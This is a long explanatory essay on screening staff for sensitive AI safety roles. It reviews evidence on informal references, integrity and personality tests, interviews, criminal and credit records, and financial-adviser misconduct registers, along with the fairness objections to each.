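Many people in AI safety came to it through *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its members often know one another, and its hiring managers use those connections to learn about candidates. In *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, Michelle Hutchinson, who has hired staff and assessed grants in the movement for more than ten years, recommends gathering references widely, including from people the candidate didn't list.

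Hutchinson's ideal referee has worked with both her and the candidate, so she knows roughly how good the referee is at the relevant skills and how freely they give praise. "Very solid" from someone who rarely praises anyone may be stronger praise than "brilliant" from someone who calls everybody brilliant, but a stranger reading the two letters would rank them the other way round. Hutchinson also thinks that referees in a small field have a reason to be truthful, since they will need the hiring manager's trust again. She contrasts this with large companies and local councils, where a reference often confirms only a job title and dates. A council can also cope with one mediocre hire more easily than a young organisation with few staff.

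Ulrik Horn, in *What I've learned from informal background checks in EA*, goes further and says that references chosen by the candidate tell you little. Before working with people or taking their money, he prefers to ask mutual contacts who have worked with them, ideally when things were going badly. He asks what went wrong, how the person handled it, and whether the contact would work closely with them again. These questions suit a sensitive role because they draw out how someone typically behaves under strain, which a trial rarely shows. Horn has twice kept his distance from someone over small signals, "nothing dramatic", and he can't know whether he was right either time.

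The best-informed referees usually have a conflict of interest. A close colleague knows a candidate's faults but is probably also a friend, and a researcher who praises a labmate's grant application may benefit if the lab wins the money. Hutchinson consults such people anyway but gives their views less weight. As an example of excessive caution, she describes an organisation that barred departing staff from helping to choose their replacements, although they knew the job best. Her approach works when the conflict is visible, but an unnoticed conflict does more damage, as when a manager praises an employee to get rid of them.

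A candidate's listed referees can miss serious trouble or keep quiet about it. In 2023 a former manager of the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people in effective altruism and AI safety, described one such case in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. Two people from an organisation applied to visit, and the referees one of them listed were positive, some strongly so. Somebody else strongly warned the manager against inviting them, citing former employees who felt badly treated over pay but feared retaliation if they came forward.

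The manager let the visitors in for a week because he thought a rule excluding people on vague, anonymous reports would be easy to abuse. After a second warning during the visit, he spent 100 to 200 hours investigating and concluded that the complaints were largely justified. He told readers that he had gone looking for negative information, and the organisation disputed 85 claims in his account. The informal contact raised a concern in one conversation, but checking it took weeks of interviews that left the two sides still disagreeing, which is more work than an employer could do for every candidate.

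### Objections to informal references, and replies

The first complaint is that hiring managers ask for informal references without the candidate's consent. A commenter on Hutchinson's essay, who also hires people, now turns down most of these requests or asks the hiring manager to get the candidate's agreement first. Some requests were about people the commenter managed at the time. Those people had already mentioned that they were job-hunting, but if they hadn't, the commenter would have learned it from the request. Holloway's *Checking References*, a hiring guide, says never to contact anyone at a candidate's current employer without the candidate's consent, for the same reason.

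A professor at an American public university made the fullest case against the practice in *Undisclosed off-list reference checks*, drawing on faculty searches between 2012 and 2015. In one, an administrator overruled the committee's first choice because of a conversation with someone the candidate hadn't listed. Nobody wrote down what that person said, and the committee received only a vague account. In another, a phone call turned up troubling information about a candidate, but nobody verified it or asked the candidate about it. The candidate got the offer but joined under suspicion. The professor argues that a check made to confirm a suspicion tends to confirm it, and that a fair method would treat every finalist alike. These cases come from one critic at one university, but the same errors could happen in other settings.

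Asking for consent answers much of this. An employer can tell finalists that it will speak to people they haven't named, and invite them to rule out anyone who must not know they are job hunting. It can also ask the candidate about any serious criticism without naming the source. But some candidates may withdraw when asked for consent. In two of the professor's searches, finalists withdrew immediately after an administrator asked permission to contact people off their lists. They may have had something to hide, or they may have been honest people who disliked the request, and the professor does not claim that the request caused either withdrawal. The employer would lose some candidates of both kinds without knowing how many of each.

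Informal references also favour people the field already knows. A newcomer from a bank or a government laboratory has no mutual acquaintance who can speak frankly about them, so the hiring manager hears either nothing or the impression of someone who met them once at a conference. The commenter who objected on consent also called these references "really biasing". The fairest remedy is probably to find two of the newcomer's former managers and talk to each at length. That takes more time than messaging a friend, and Horn admits that speed is part of the appeal.

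Some referees have signed *non-disparagement agreements*, contracts that forbid them to criticise a former employer. They may have to decline a reference request and may be unable to explain why, and the hiring manager can easily take their silence as a hint about the candidate. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), had seen an OpenAI leaving agreement that banned criticism of the company for life and made it a violation even to admit that the ban existed. People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. After her report OpenAI released some former staff from the ban, though *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that the release emails had probably not reached everyone. The post invited people who were free of the ban to say so publicly, so that outsiders could tell who could speak.

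A hiring manager can borrow that idea by first asking every referee whether they are free to be critical. A referee who is free will say yes, but one who avoids the question may be under a contract. In that case, the manager should find someone else to ask and not count the evasion against the candidate.

Candidates have no such protection against a bad reference. As Fortune (2024) points out, they may get a rejection and never learn the reason. The same commenter on Hutchinson's essay complained that managers learn little from hiring rounds because they never see how the people they rejected would have done. Someone replied that people in the movement tend to apply to several similar organisations, so managers can see how the people they rejected do elsewhere. That works less well if the next employer heard the same bad reference. Another reader proposed letting a small, random share of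 rejected candidates through to the next stage to see how they do, and the commenter liked the idea. This would be an easy way to check a work test, since the employer would have the results by the next stage, but checking a doubt about someone's discretion would mean giving that person secrets and waiting for years.

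## How well tests, interviews and references predict misconduct

Employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have behaved, but psychologists have studied for decades how hired applicants turned out. Much of this work concerns *integrity tests*, questionnaires that ask applicants about honesty at work, such as whether they have ever stolen from an employer. Other studies cover personality questionnaires, interviews, work samples and references. The firmest results are about job performance. Results about misconduct vary a great deal depending on who reports it.

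### How a validity study works

The cleanest way to find out whether a test predicts misconduct is a *predictive* study. A researcher gives every applicant the test and keeps the scores from the employer, who hires as usual. A year or more later, the researcher checks how closely the scores match the new employees' conduct. The researcher withholds the scores because an employer who saw them would hire few low scorers, leaving too few to show whether low scores predict misconduct. This problem, called *range restriction*, usually makes a test look weaker than it would across all applicants.

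Most researchers use a quicker design, the *concurrent* study, in which they test current employees and look at their conduct over the same period. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80% of the studies behind common hiring methods are concurrent. But current employees gain little by lying on the test, and their employer may have dismissed the worst offenders before the study began.

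The researcher also needs a measure of conduct. Researchers can ask employees, usually in confidence, how often they have stolen, arrived late or falsified a record. These self-reports include misconduct that nobody else noticed. However, a person who admits to theft on the test will probably admit to it in the survey, and a liar will deny it in both, so test and survey results match partly because they come from the same person. Asking supervisors avoids this problem, but people hide misconduct from supervisors. Company records show only what the employer caught and chose to write down.

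Using records also lowers a correlation for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose a test correlates at 0.42 with how badly people behave, and the company's records show only which employees were in the worst 5%. If scores and conduct follow bell curves, the test will correlate at only about 0.20 with the records, because the other 95% all look the same in them. Neither a low correlation with records nor a high correlation with self-reports proves how good a test is.

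### The dispute over integrity tests

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, pooled 665 correlations from 576,460 data points. They concluded that integrity tests predicted both job performance and misconduct, with positive correlations in every setting. Their best-known figure, 0.41, is the correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance.

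That figure rests on 23 predictive studies of applicants, in which the average correlation was 0.25. Supervisors' ratings are a noisy measure of performance, with an estimated reliability of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Ones and her colleagues divided 0.25 by the square root of 0.52 and got 0.35. They then adjusted for range restriction, which brought it to 0.41. These corrections are meant to estimate what an employer wants to know, which is how well a test tracks real performance among all applicants. But together they raised the observed correlation by nearly two-thirds, so the result depends heavily on whether they were right.

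In studies of applicants that didn't rely on self-reports, integrity tests predicted a broad mix of disruptive behaviour better than they predicted theft alone. This finding matters more for sensitive roles because theft is the closest thing in these studies to copying a model's weights.

Much of the evidence on integrity tests came from unpublished data held by the companies that sell them, which worried other psychologists. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, therefore set stricter rules about which studies to include. They kept 104, with test publishers and other researchers contributing in similar proportions. The corrected validity for job performance fell to 0.15. For misconduct it was 0.32, but this average hid a wide spread:

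| How the researchers measured misconduct | Corrected validity |
|---|---|
| Employees' reports about themselves | 0.42 |
| Company records | 0.15 |
| Reports by other people | 0.11 |

Flagging the 100 worst scorers among 1,000 hires on an integrity test with a validity of 0.42 would catch, on average, a little over two of the five people whose conduct was worst. With a validity of 0.15, it would catch about one, and picking 100 names at random would catch an average of 0.5. The true validity probably lies somewhere between 0.15 and 0.42, since self-reports overstate it and records understate it.

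Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that the corrected validity for job performance was 0.27 in studies written by test publishers and 0.12 in the others. Publishers have an obvious reason to withhold disappointing studies. The comparison covers only job performance, so it is a reason to be cautious about publishers' misconduct figures but doesn't show how far to discount them.

Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, rejected the new estimates. They objected that the database was incomplete, that some of its scales were not integrity tests, and that the corrections for range restriction were faulty. They also argued that a gap between publishers' results and other researchers' results doesn't prove bias. The gap could arise, for example, if publishers more often studied real applicants and academics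 more often studied current employees. Checking this would require comparing publishers with other researchers within each kind of study, and they considered the lack of a full analysis of this kind a serious weakness.

Ten years later, in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to settle on a single estimate of how well integrity tests predict job performance. The 1993 and 2012 meta-analyses had each based their main estimate on about two dozen predictive studies covering roughly 7,000 people. After redoing the corrections, Sackett's team got 0.44 from the 1993 data and 0.18 from the 2012 data. Sackett had already examined the two meta-analyses with Neal Schmitt, and neither the rules for including studies, nor the corrections, nor chance seemed to explain the difference. The two papers didn't give enough detail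 for an outsider to check them study by study, so the 2022 team took a weighted average, 0.31.

That average is a compromise between two results that nobody can reconcile, and validity also varies widely between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that an integrity test's validity is below 0.05 in about a tenth of settings and above 0.57 in another tenth. An employer can't easily tell which kind of setting it is in. The 2022 re-estimate did not cover misconduct, so the 2012 figures remain the best guide to it, subject to the objections above.

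### Personality traits

Personality questionnaires measure general traits instead of asking directly about theft. One model, HEXACO, describes personality with six broad traits, including *honesty-humility*, the tendency to be genuine and fair with other people. *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* (Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, 2020) pooled 29 studies of how these traits relate to misconduct such as stealing, coming in late or insulting colleagues.

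Of the six broad traits, honesty-humility had the strongest link with misconduct. Its corrected correlation was −0.42, so people who scored higher tended to behave better. Conscientiousness, which covers diligence and self-discipline, followed at −0.39. The narrower traits that make up each broad trait differed a good deal. Within honesty-humility, fairness, which concerns avoiding fraud, reached −0.52, compared with −0.30 for modesty and −0.25 for avoidance of greed. Fairness alone explained about 19% of the differences in misconduct between people, and all six broad traits together explained 24%. Fairness, diligence and prudence together explained 26%, so on this evidence an employer who wanted a personality measure would lose little by asking only about those three.

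These questionnaires probably predict misconduct much less well in hiring than in the studies. The fairness scale asks people whether they would commit fraud, and the studies then mostly asked the same people whether they had broken rules at work, so the high correlation partly reflects people answering similar questions similarly. Only one of the 29 samples, with 260 people, is labelled as job applicants. The links for honesty-humility and fairness were also weaker when researchers measured the trait and the conduct at different times. Employers always face this gap, because they have to measure the trait before they can observe the conduct.

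### Applicants who say what the employer wants to hear

Job applicants have a reason to lie that research volunteers don't. In *Toxic Workers*, Housman and Minor (2015) studied how this affects answers to a simple question about rules. They used data from a company that sells job-testing software, covering 58,542 hourly workers at 11 firms in frontline service jobs such as customer care and telephone sales. When applying, these workers had to choose between a statement that rules exist to be followed and one that people sometimes have to break them to get something done. Housman and Minor then looked at which workers were fired for an egregious breach of company policy, such as sexual harassment, violence, fraud or falsifying documents. About 4.5% were.

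The workers who had endorsed following rules were at about 25% greater risk of such a dismissal at any given time. Based on the HEXACO research, conscientious people should have been at lower risk. Housman and Minor suggest that some applicants give whichever answer they think will get them the job, and that these applicants are also more willing to break rules later. Minor told the Harvard Gazette (2015) that people who claim never to break rules are "much more likely to be terminated for breaking the rules".

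"Much more likely" overstates the difference. If half the workers had picked each answer, a 25% difference in risk would mean that about 5% of those who said they follow the rules lost their jobs this way, compared with about 4% of the others. An interviewer who suspected everyone who promised to follow the rules would be wrong about 95% of the time.

The result may also come from how the firms chose workers rather than from lying. If they hired on the overall test score, applicants who gave the less pleasing answer about rules would have needed stronger answers elsewhere to get in. The rule-benders who were hired would have been better than average in other ways. Housman and Minor argue that their findings are causal because new workers joined their first team more or less at random. Random placement prevents one supervisor's habits from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't randomize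 the workers' attitudes.

Another measure in the same data is harder to fake because it compares applicants' claims with their performance and doesn't rely on them to admit anything. Applicants rated their own computer skills and then took a test of them. About 34% overstated their skills and 11% understated them. Workers who overstated their skills by one standard deviation more than average had about a 15% higher risk of dismissal for misconduct. Housman and Minor interpret this as overconfidence, though they accept that it could be dishonesty. An AI safety organisation could use a similar check by asking candidates how well they know a method before testing them on it.

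Honest answers can also count against a candidate. *Toward a Typology of Counterproductive Employees* sorts employees by the pattern of their misconduct. One group reported frequent misconduct of nearly every kind. Others admitted only to common lapses, such as wasting time or poor attendance, and reported less of these than the average employee. Many integrity tests ask about petty lapses in past jobs, so they could screen out people from the milder groups. An applicant who admits to once taking home a box of pens might then score worse than one who lies, which is a bad result for a role that depends on people owning up to mistakes.

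### Screening AI staff for dark traits

A proposal for protecting AI companies, chip makers and regulators from insiders recommends screening new staff for "dark personality traits", including narcissism, self-promotion, emotional coldness, deceitfulness and aggressiveness. It later notes that applicants may mask these traits, calls screening for them impractical, and focuses on supporting employees' wellbeing instead.

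Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), which psychologists call the *dark triad*, are associated with misconduct. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues in which the three traits together explained about 28% of the differences in misconduct, more than the six HEXACO traits did. But Housman and Minor point out that much of the research on unethical conduct at work relies on surveys and self-reports, so the 28% figure probably has the same weakness as the 0.42 for integrity tests.

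Boudreaux and colleagues surveyed 762 people recruited through websites that pay for research tasks. Most had jobs elsewhere. They filled in one questionnaire on ordinary personality and another on traits that can damage a career under pressure, then reported how often they had committed 11 kinds of misconduct. The 18 personality scales explained between 8% and 16% of the differences in how often people reported misconduct, depending on the kind. Some of that is chance, since 18 sets of random numbers fitted to about 700 people would appear to explain 2% to 3%. Three of the four researchers work for the company that publishes the questionnaires.

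The category closest to a sensitive role was misuse of information, which includes destroying or falsifying company records. Its strongest predictor was a scale called Leisurely, which identifies people who seem cooperative but quietly resist, with a correlation of 0.27. Low emotional stability came next. The scale for boldness and grandiosity, the nearest to narcissism, had a correlation of only 0.07, and the one for social withdrawal had 0.10. Screening out self-promoters and withdrawn people would therefore have done little to identify those who misused information. But the evidence is thin, because the questionnaire wasn't designed to measure the dark triad and hardly anyone reported misusing information. The average score was 5.7, where 5 means never having done any of it.

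All of these people were volunteers with nothing to gain from looking good. In a real application, a deceitful person has good reason to lie on the questionnaire, and a clever one can learn how it works or ask a chatbot how to answer it. "Emotional coldness" could also describe a shy researcher who dislikes small talk. The links were weak even under these favourable conditions, so a dark-trait score shouldn't decide whether anyone gets a job. The employer would do better to look for actual deceit, such as a false claim on a CV.

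### Interviews, work samples and references

The usual hiring methods are backed by better evidence than personality tests are, but most of it is about how well people do the job. Sackett and colleagues list each method's validity for predicting overall job performance. *Structured interviews*, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers against a set standard, have the highest average, at 0.42. Unstructured interviews, which are closer to a conversation, average 0.19. Methods that sample the work, or ask what a person did in similar work, generally predict performance better than methods that measure a general trait.

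| Method | Average validity for job performance | About nine in ten settings exceed | Evidence on misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | Not measured separately |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | Not measured separately |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.15 against company records, 0.42 against self-reports |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.21 | 0.02 | About 0.39, mostly against self-reports |
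| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | Not measured separately |

Some of these numbers may be revised upward. Sackett's team removed many of the corrections for range restriction that earlier researchers had applied, but other psychologists, including In-Sue Oh, argue that such corrections can matter even in concurrent studies.

The larger difficulty for vetting is that some supervisors in these studies probably counted misconduct in "overall job performance" and others probably didn't, and Sackett and colleagues note that the published studies often don't specify which. So the 0.42 for structured interviews doesn't directly measure how well an interviewer can recognise someone who will leak. Klehe and Latham found that questions about past choices predicted students' everyday teamwork, which gives some reason for hope, but cooperating with classmates is very different from keeping secrets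 under pressure.

Work samples could favour the wrong people if the employer rewards speed. Housman and Minor's data include how quickly and how well some of the workers handled customers. Workers one standard deviation slower than average had a 56% lower risk of being fired for misconduct, and those whose quality was one standard deviation higher than average had a 27% lower risk. Speed in a call centre is different from speed in research, but an employer that uses a tightly timed programming test might want to give more weight to whether candidates check their answers.

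Sackett's table does not include references. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) says in *Reference Checking* that references usefully predict supervisors' ratings, success in training, promotion potential and staff turnover, but does not list misconduct. OPM advises asking the same questions about every applicant, and it prefers telephone calls to written requests because the caller can follow up on vague answers and people speak more candidly.

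*Web-based Multisource Reference Checking* (Hedricks, Robie and Oswald, 2013) comes closest to testing whether references predict misconduct. In the system it studied, several people rated each candidate through a website. The ratings predicted who would later leave involuntarily, but not who would choose to leave. Encouragingly, former colleagues seem to know something about a person that matters to the next employer. However, employers also dismiss people for poor work, so the result doesn't show whether the ratings predicted dishonesty or inability to do the job.

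Referees also tend to be too kind. *New research*, from the reference-checking software company Refapp, summarises experiments with more than 1,700 managers in the US and the UK. The managers rated employees more favourably in an online reference than in private. This seems to be partly because managers see an employee's performance as a reflection of their own. Their ratings, including those of misconduct, became less generous when the researchers told them to take the hiring manager's point of view. One of the researchers works for Refapp, which has an interest in showing that it can fix the problem. But the instruction is easy to try. A hiring manager could ask a referee, "If you were filling this post and would be responsible for any leak, what would you want to know about this person?"

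Refapp also reports that 9% of the candidates it assesses with its misconduct questions get a negative remark. These remarks cover frequent lateness and careless use of company resources as well as conduct that led to disciplinary action, so an employer who sees one should ask what happened. The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate* (2024) recommends using references only as the last step, after better-established methods. That makes sense for judging ability but is riskier for a sensitive role, because by then the employer has usually settled on a favourite and may not want to hear bad news.

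### From call centres to research teams

Most of the people in these studies did jobs very unlike evaluating dangerous models. The workers in Housman and Minor's data were paid by the hour, and more than 90% of the time they worked fell within their first year in the job. Their supervisors could count their calls, and harassment or violence at work tends to come to light quickly. But a researcher may work for years with little supervision, and copying a file to the wrong place can look like ordinary work. Dismissal records would therefore miss even more misconduct in a research team than in a call centre.

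Motives differ as well. People who break rules in a call centre are often selfish or careless, and the traits in these studies pick up some of that. But someone might leak an AI company's documents because they believe the public is in danger. That person could score very well on honesty-humility, and a test of fairness would rank them among the safest hires. The test could not have predicted the leak, whether or not it was justified, or that an employee would give in to blackmail.

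Applicants for AI safety jobs may also resemble one another more than applicants for shop work do. Many chose the field because they want to prevent harm, and most have spent years in universities. If nearly everyone scores high on honesty, their scores will differ only slightly and partly by chance, which will lower the test's validity. Sackett and colleagues think a trait could easily matter more in some jobs than in others, though they see no clear reason why a knowledge test made for accountants should predict better than one made for engineers.

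The effect of colleagues may carry over to AI safety roles better than the effect of any trait. In Housman and Minor's main analysis, the strongest predictor of dismissal for misconduct was working in a team with many others whom the firm eventually dismissed for the same reason. A one standard deviation increase in that exposure went with a 46% greater risk, a larger increase than for self-interest, overconfidence or professed rule-following. Some of this may reflect strict supervisors who dismissed many people. But if misconduct also spreads between colleagues, an employer that tolerates small breaches loses some of the benefit of its vetting.

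Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look for existing validity studies from situations like their own. An AI safety organisation is unlikely to find one, so it might want to test a method on its own staff. But to have a good chance of detecting a validity of 0.15, it would need to follow about 350 hires, even if it could measure everyone's conduct on a scale instead of recording only rare disasters. Few nonprofits in the field will hire that many people in a decade. Several organisations could pool their interview scores, reference ratings and later conduct records, if their employees agreed.

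## What a record of past conduct predicts

Most AI safety organisations are too small to study whether past misconduct predicts later behaviour among their own staff. But the US armed forces, call-centre companies and financial regulators keep files on thousands or millions of workers, and researchers have used these to test whether people with past misconduct on record go on to behave worse than colleagues without any. Candidates can't improve a record by giving flattering answers, as they can with a questionnaire.

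### Criminal records

American law bars people convicted of a felony from the armed forces unless the military grants a waiver. Lundquist, Pager and Strader (2018), in *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, followed 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009. About 5,000 of them had felony records, according to The Society Pages (2016). According to a summary from UMass Amherst, Lundquist's university, this group was no more likely than other enlistees to drop out because of poor performance, and 32% more likely to reach the rank of sergeant. However, the military discharged 6.6% of them for a legal offence, compared with 5% of enlistees without a felony record, a difference of about 80 discharges in a group of 5,000.

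The military had checked these recruits unusually carefully. Before granting a waiver, it considered the person's age at the time of the offence, the circumstances, their qualifications and their references, and interviewed them. It looked more closely at people with more serious offences. Recruits with lesser offences did worse than recruits with no record, including on misconduct, and the researchers suggest this may be because the military examined them less closely. If so, careful review of each case can remove much of the risk that a record signals. However, the military's constant supervision, which few civilian jobs have, may also have kept people out of trouble.

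Minor, Persico and Weiss (2018), in *Criminal background and job performance*, studied 10,699 people hired into sales and customer service jobs, mostly at American call centres. About 11% had a criminal record. Employees with a record were less likely to quit than their colleagues and stayed about 19 days longer, in jobs that lasted 169 days on average. Salespeople with a record were about 34% more likely to lose their jobs for misconduct. The link between a record and misconduct was about 40% weaker in customer service and might be due to chance.

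Only 5.9% of all the salespeople lost their jobs for misconduct, so a 34% increase probably means a rate of about 7.6% for those with a record and 5.7% for those without. "Misconduct" could also mean frequent absence or swearing. Minor and colleagues saw only people who were hired, and those with records had probably overcome some reluctance from employers by being stronger in other ways. Rejected applicants with records might have done worse.

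They also compared firms that collected criminal records with firms that didn't, and found no difference in how often employees committed misconduct. The firms that collected records may have had riskier jobs to fill, which could hide a benefit of the check, but the result still gives little reason to rely on it.

Old offences should count for less than recent ones. Lundquist and colleagues review research which found that nearly 60% of reoffending happens within a year, and that people with an old arrest eventually become almost indistinguishable from everyone else.

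### Credit history

About half of American employers consider credit history when they hire, according to *Disparate Impact?*, usually on the grounds that people who pay their bills on time are responsible. But when Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer compared employees' credit histories with their work records in 2012, they found no link with performance ratings or citations for misconduct, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring*. An earlier study by the same pair covered 178 people in financial services and collections jobs, 70 of whom were no longer employed, according to Demos' *Discrediting Workers*. A study of that size would probably miss a correlation below about 0.2, and even integrity tests correlate at only 0.15 with company records. So credit history could weakly predict misconduct without the researchers detecting it.

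The best evidence for credit checks is about job performance. *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores* combined employees' actual credit scores with data from their supervisors. People with higher scores were more conscientious, did their tasks better and helped more at work. Credit scores did not predict misconduct, although conscientious people report less misconduct in surveys. That finding is weaker than it looks because supervisors miss a lot of misconduct. An MIT study found that employees who developed bad credit were, on average, as productive as colleagues with better credit, according to strategy+business' *No Credit Where Credit Reports Are Due*.

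Money trouble might still lead someone to misbehave. *Does worrying about money motivate counterproductive work behavior?* (2024), a survey of 180 American workers conducted three times at two-week intervals, proposes that financial worry leads to misconduct by leaving people's basic psychological needs unmet. But a credit report is a poor measure of worry, because it can show a years-old unpaid hospital bill that no longer troubles someone and fail to show that a person with a perfect score is gambling away their savings.

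### Objections to criminal and credit checks

The main objection to criminal checks is that they shut people out of work, and some groups more than others. In experiments by the sociologist Devah Pager, a criminal record cut the chance of a callback by 50% for white applicants and 64% for African American applicants, The Society Pages reports. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law has challenged these checks because they disproportionately affect African Americans.

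Employers reply that they carry the risk. If an employee with a record harms someone, the record is usually admissible as evidence that the employer was negligent, and Minor and colleagues note that the employer can't buy private insurance against that person's misconduct. This is a good reason to look at the record, but it doesn't justify rejecting everyone who has one. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 2012 guidance asks employers to consider how long ago the offence was, whether the person has changed, and whether the crime is related to the job. That advice suits sensitive roles, since a recent conviction for stealing an employer's data is far more relevant to a job with access to model weights than a drug conviction at 19.

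Credit checks have weaker evidence behind them and raise a similar worry. Poor credit tends to go with unemployment, lack of health insurance and medical debt. Demos, which campaigns against the checks, found that people of colour were disproportionately likely to report poor credit. Employers had told one in ten of the unemployed people it surveyed that they were turned down for a job because of a credit report. Losing a job can therefore damage someone's credit and make the next job harder to get.

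One argument for credit checks is that debt makes a person easier to bribe, even when they aren't to blame for it. That is a fair concern about someone with access to model weights. But an employer could ask finalists directly whether they are under financial pressure, and offer help, without treating a low credit score as a sign of bad character.

### Disciplinary records in finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, runs BrokerCheck, a free online register of each broker's past jobs, customer complaints and disciplinary cases. Few industries let anyone look up misconduct at work in this way. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used BrokerCheck to study every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people.

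"The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" counted only the entries on advisers' records that most clearly pointed to wrongdoing, such as customer disputes that ended in a payment, final rulings by a regulator, and job losses after an allegation. It left out complaints that were still open or that the adviser had won. About 0.6% of advisers got a new misconduct entry in any one year, and about 7% had at least one in their career.

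Advisers with a past misconduct entry were about five times as likely as the average adviser to get a new one, even when the researchers compared people at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. The chance of a new entry was 11% in the year after an entry, about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. Between a quarter and a third of advisers with a record had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues calculate that only about 2% would have if misconduct were random.

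The 11% may be too high, since one bad deal can produce several complaints spread over two calendar years. Customers who look up an adviser with a blemished record may also be quicker to complain. But repeated complaints about one deal can hardly explain why advisers still had two and a half times the normal risk nine years later.

About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. Of those, 44% found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that paid less, already employed more advisers with misconduct records, and were less likely to fire people for new misconduct. The new employers could have read the register, so some of them presumably knew about the misconduct and didn't mind.

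### Private conduct

In 2015 hackers published the customer data of Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, matched the names and billing addresses of paying users to lists of professionals. They started with 960 male Chicago police officers who had received serious or repeated complaints, and paired each with an officer who had almost no complaints, was of similar age and experience, and worked in the same district. Among the officers with complaints, 2.9% had paid the site, compared with 1.3% of the others.

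Among 1,319 male financial advisers with recent misconduct, 3.3% had paid to use the infidelity website Ashley Madison, compared with 1.4% of matched colleagues, or about 44 men against 18. Among advisers with no earlier misconduct, the odds of misconduct were about three times as high for paying users as for other men. Of the people whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission had sued over alleged fraud, 4.1% had paid to use the site, against 2.3% of similar advisers. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had paid to use it were also about twice as likely to face a shareholder lawsuit or have to correct their accounts.

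The result held in all four settings, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers cite estimates that 20% to 40% of men have an affair at some point, and paying a website to arrange one may reflect a different character from falling in love with a colleague. An employer also can't decently use the finding, because the data were stolen and most people would think an applicant's affairs are none of an employer's business.

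### Which records predict best

Researchers have tested three kinds of record as predictors among American financial advisers, so the three can be compared. Law and Mills (2019) found in *Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection* that advisers with a criminal record from before they joined the profession were over 30% more likely to receive customer complaints later. About 2.3% of advisers had such a record, according to an earlier version of the study, Law's *Do Financial Gatekeepers Under-Protect Investors?*. The figures below for disciplinary and criminal records are rough calculations from the published rates.

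| What a check finds | Share of advisers with new trouble who have it | Share of other advisers who have it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past misconduct in the same job | about 34% | about 7% | about 5 |
| Payment to the infidelity website | 3.3% | 1.4% | about 2.4 |
| Criminal record from before the job | about 3% | 2.3% | about 1.3 |

Records of similar misconduct seem to predict misconduct better than general records do. A firm that refused everyone with a disciplinary entry would avoid about a third of each year's misconduct, while one that refused everyone with a criminal record would avoid about 3% of its complaints. But most of the people either firm refused would have caused no trouble. Even among advisers with a disciplinary entry, about 97% have no new entry in a given year.

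The comparison somewhat favours disciplinary records, because many of their entries were recent, while the criminal records dated from before the advisers' careers in finance. Law and Mills also counted complaints, while Egan and colleagues counted mostly proven or settled cases. Criminal records did better at predicting the worst complaints. Customers were three times as likely to complain about the behaviour of advisers with criminal records and allege fraud.

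Egan and colleagues followed people forward in time, which is the direction in which an employer has to predict. Griffin and colleagues started with known offenders and looked back, so they can't always show that the infidelity came before the misconduct. Like most validity studies, all of these leave out rejected applicants.

### What AI safety employers can't look up

AI safety employers mostly lack the record of past conduct that predicts best. The field appears to have no equivalent of BrokerCheck, where an employer could find out that a candidate had leaked a confidential evaluation at their last job. The British civil service's fraud register doesn't cover companies or nonprofits.

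Many candidates are also young. The average adviser in the finance data had 11 years of experience, while a candidate for a research job may have three, or none outside a university. Suppose a dishonest person has a 3% chance of getting caught in any year, which is about the rate for advisers with a record. After three years, 91% of such people would still have a clean record, and after 11 years, 72% would. So a clean record is only weak evidence of honesty, and almost no evidence when the candidate is 24.

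Some misconduct leaves no record because the parties settle. An employer that discovers a breach may agree to keep quiet and let the person resign, to avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity. The next employer then sees an ordinary departure.

Records lose information this way even in finance, where settled disputes go on the register. Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase a complaint, and a customer who has already been paid has little reason to object. The InvestmentNews report *Finra efforts fail to reduce brokers' record-cleansing* (2015) cites a count by lawyers who represent investors, in which arbitrators granted 87.8% of these requests in cases that ended in a settlement or an agreed award.

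### Would a shared register help?

AI safety organisations could set up a register of serious breaches that all of them could search. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, provide some of the best evidence for it. They found that brokers who won the erasure of a misconduct entry were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the erased entries had contained useful warnings. Using the random assignment of arbitrators, they also found that brokers who won an erasure reoffended more than those who were refused one. This suggests that a visible record restrains people, perhaps because employers and customers watch them more closely.

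Erasing an entry also improved brokers' long-term careers, so an entry harms a broker's career, and harms it just as much if the broker did nothing wrong. An opinion piece in InvestmentNews, *The broker's case for a chance at a clean record*, argues that brokers lose out under the current process. A false entry would do more harm in AI safety, where a few dozen employers might all consult the same list.

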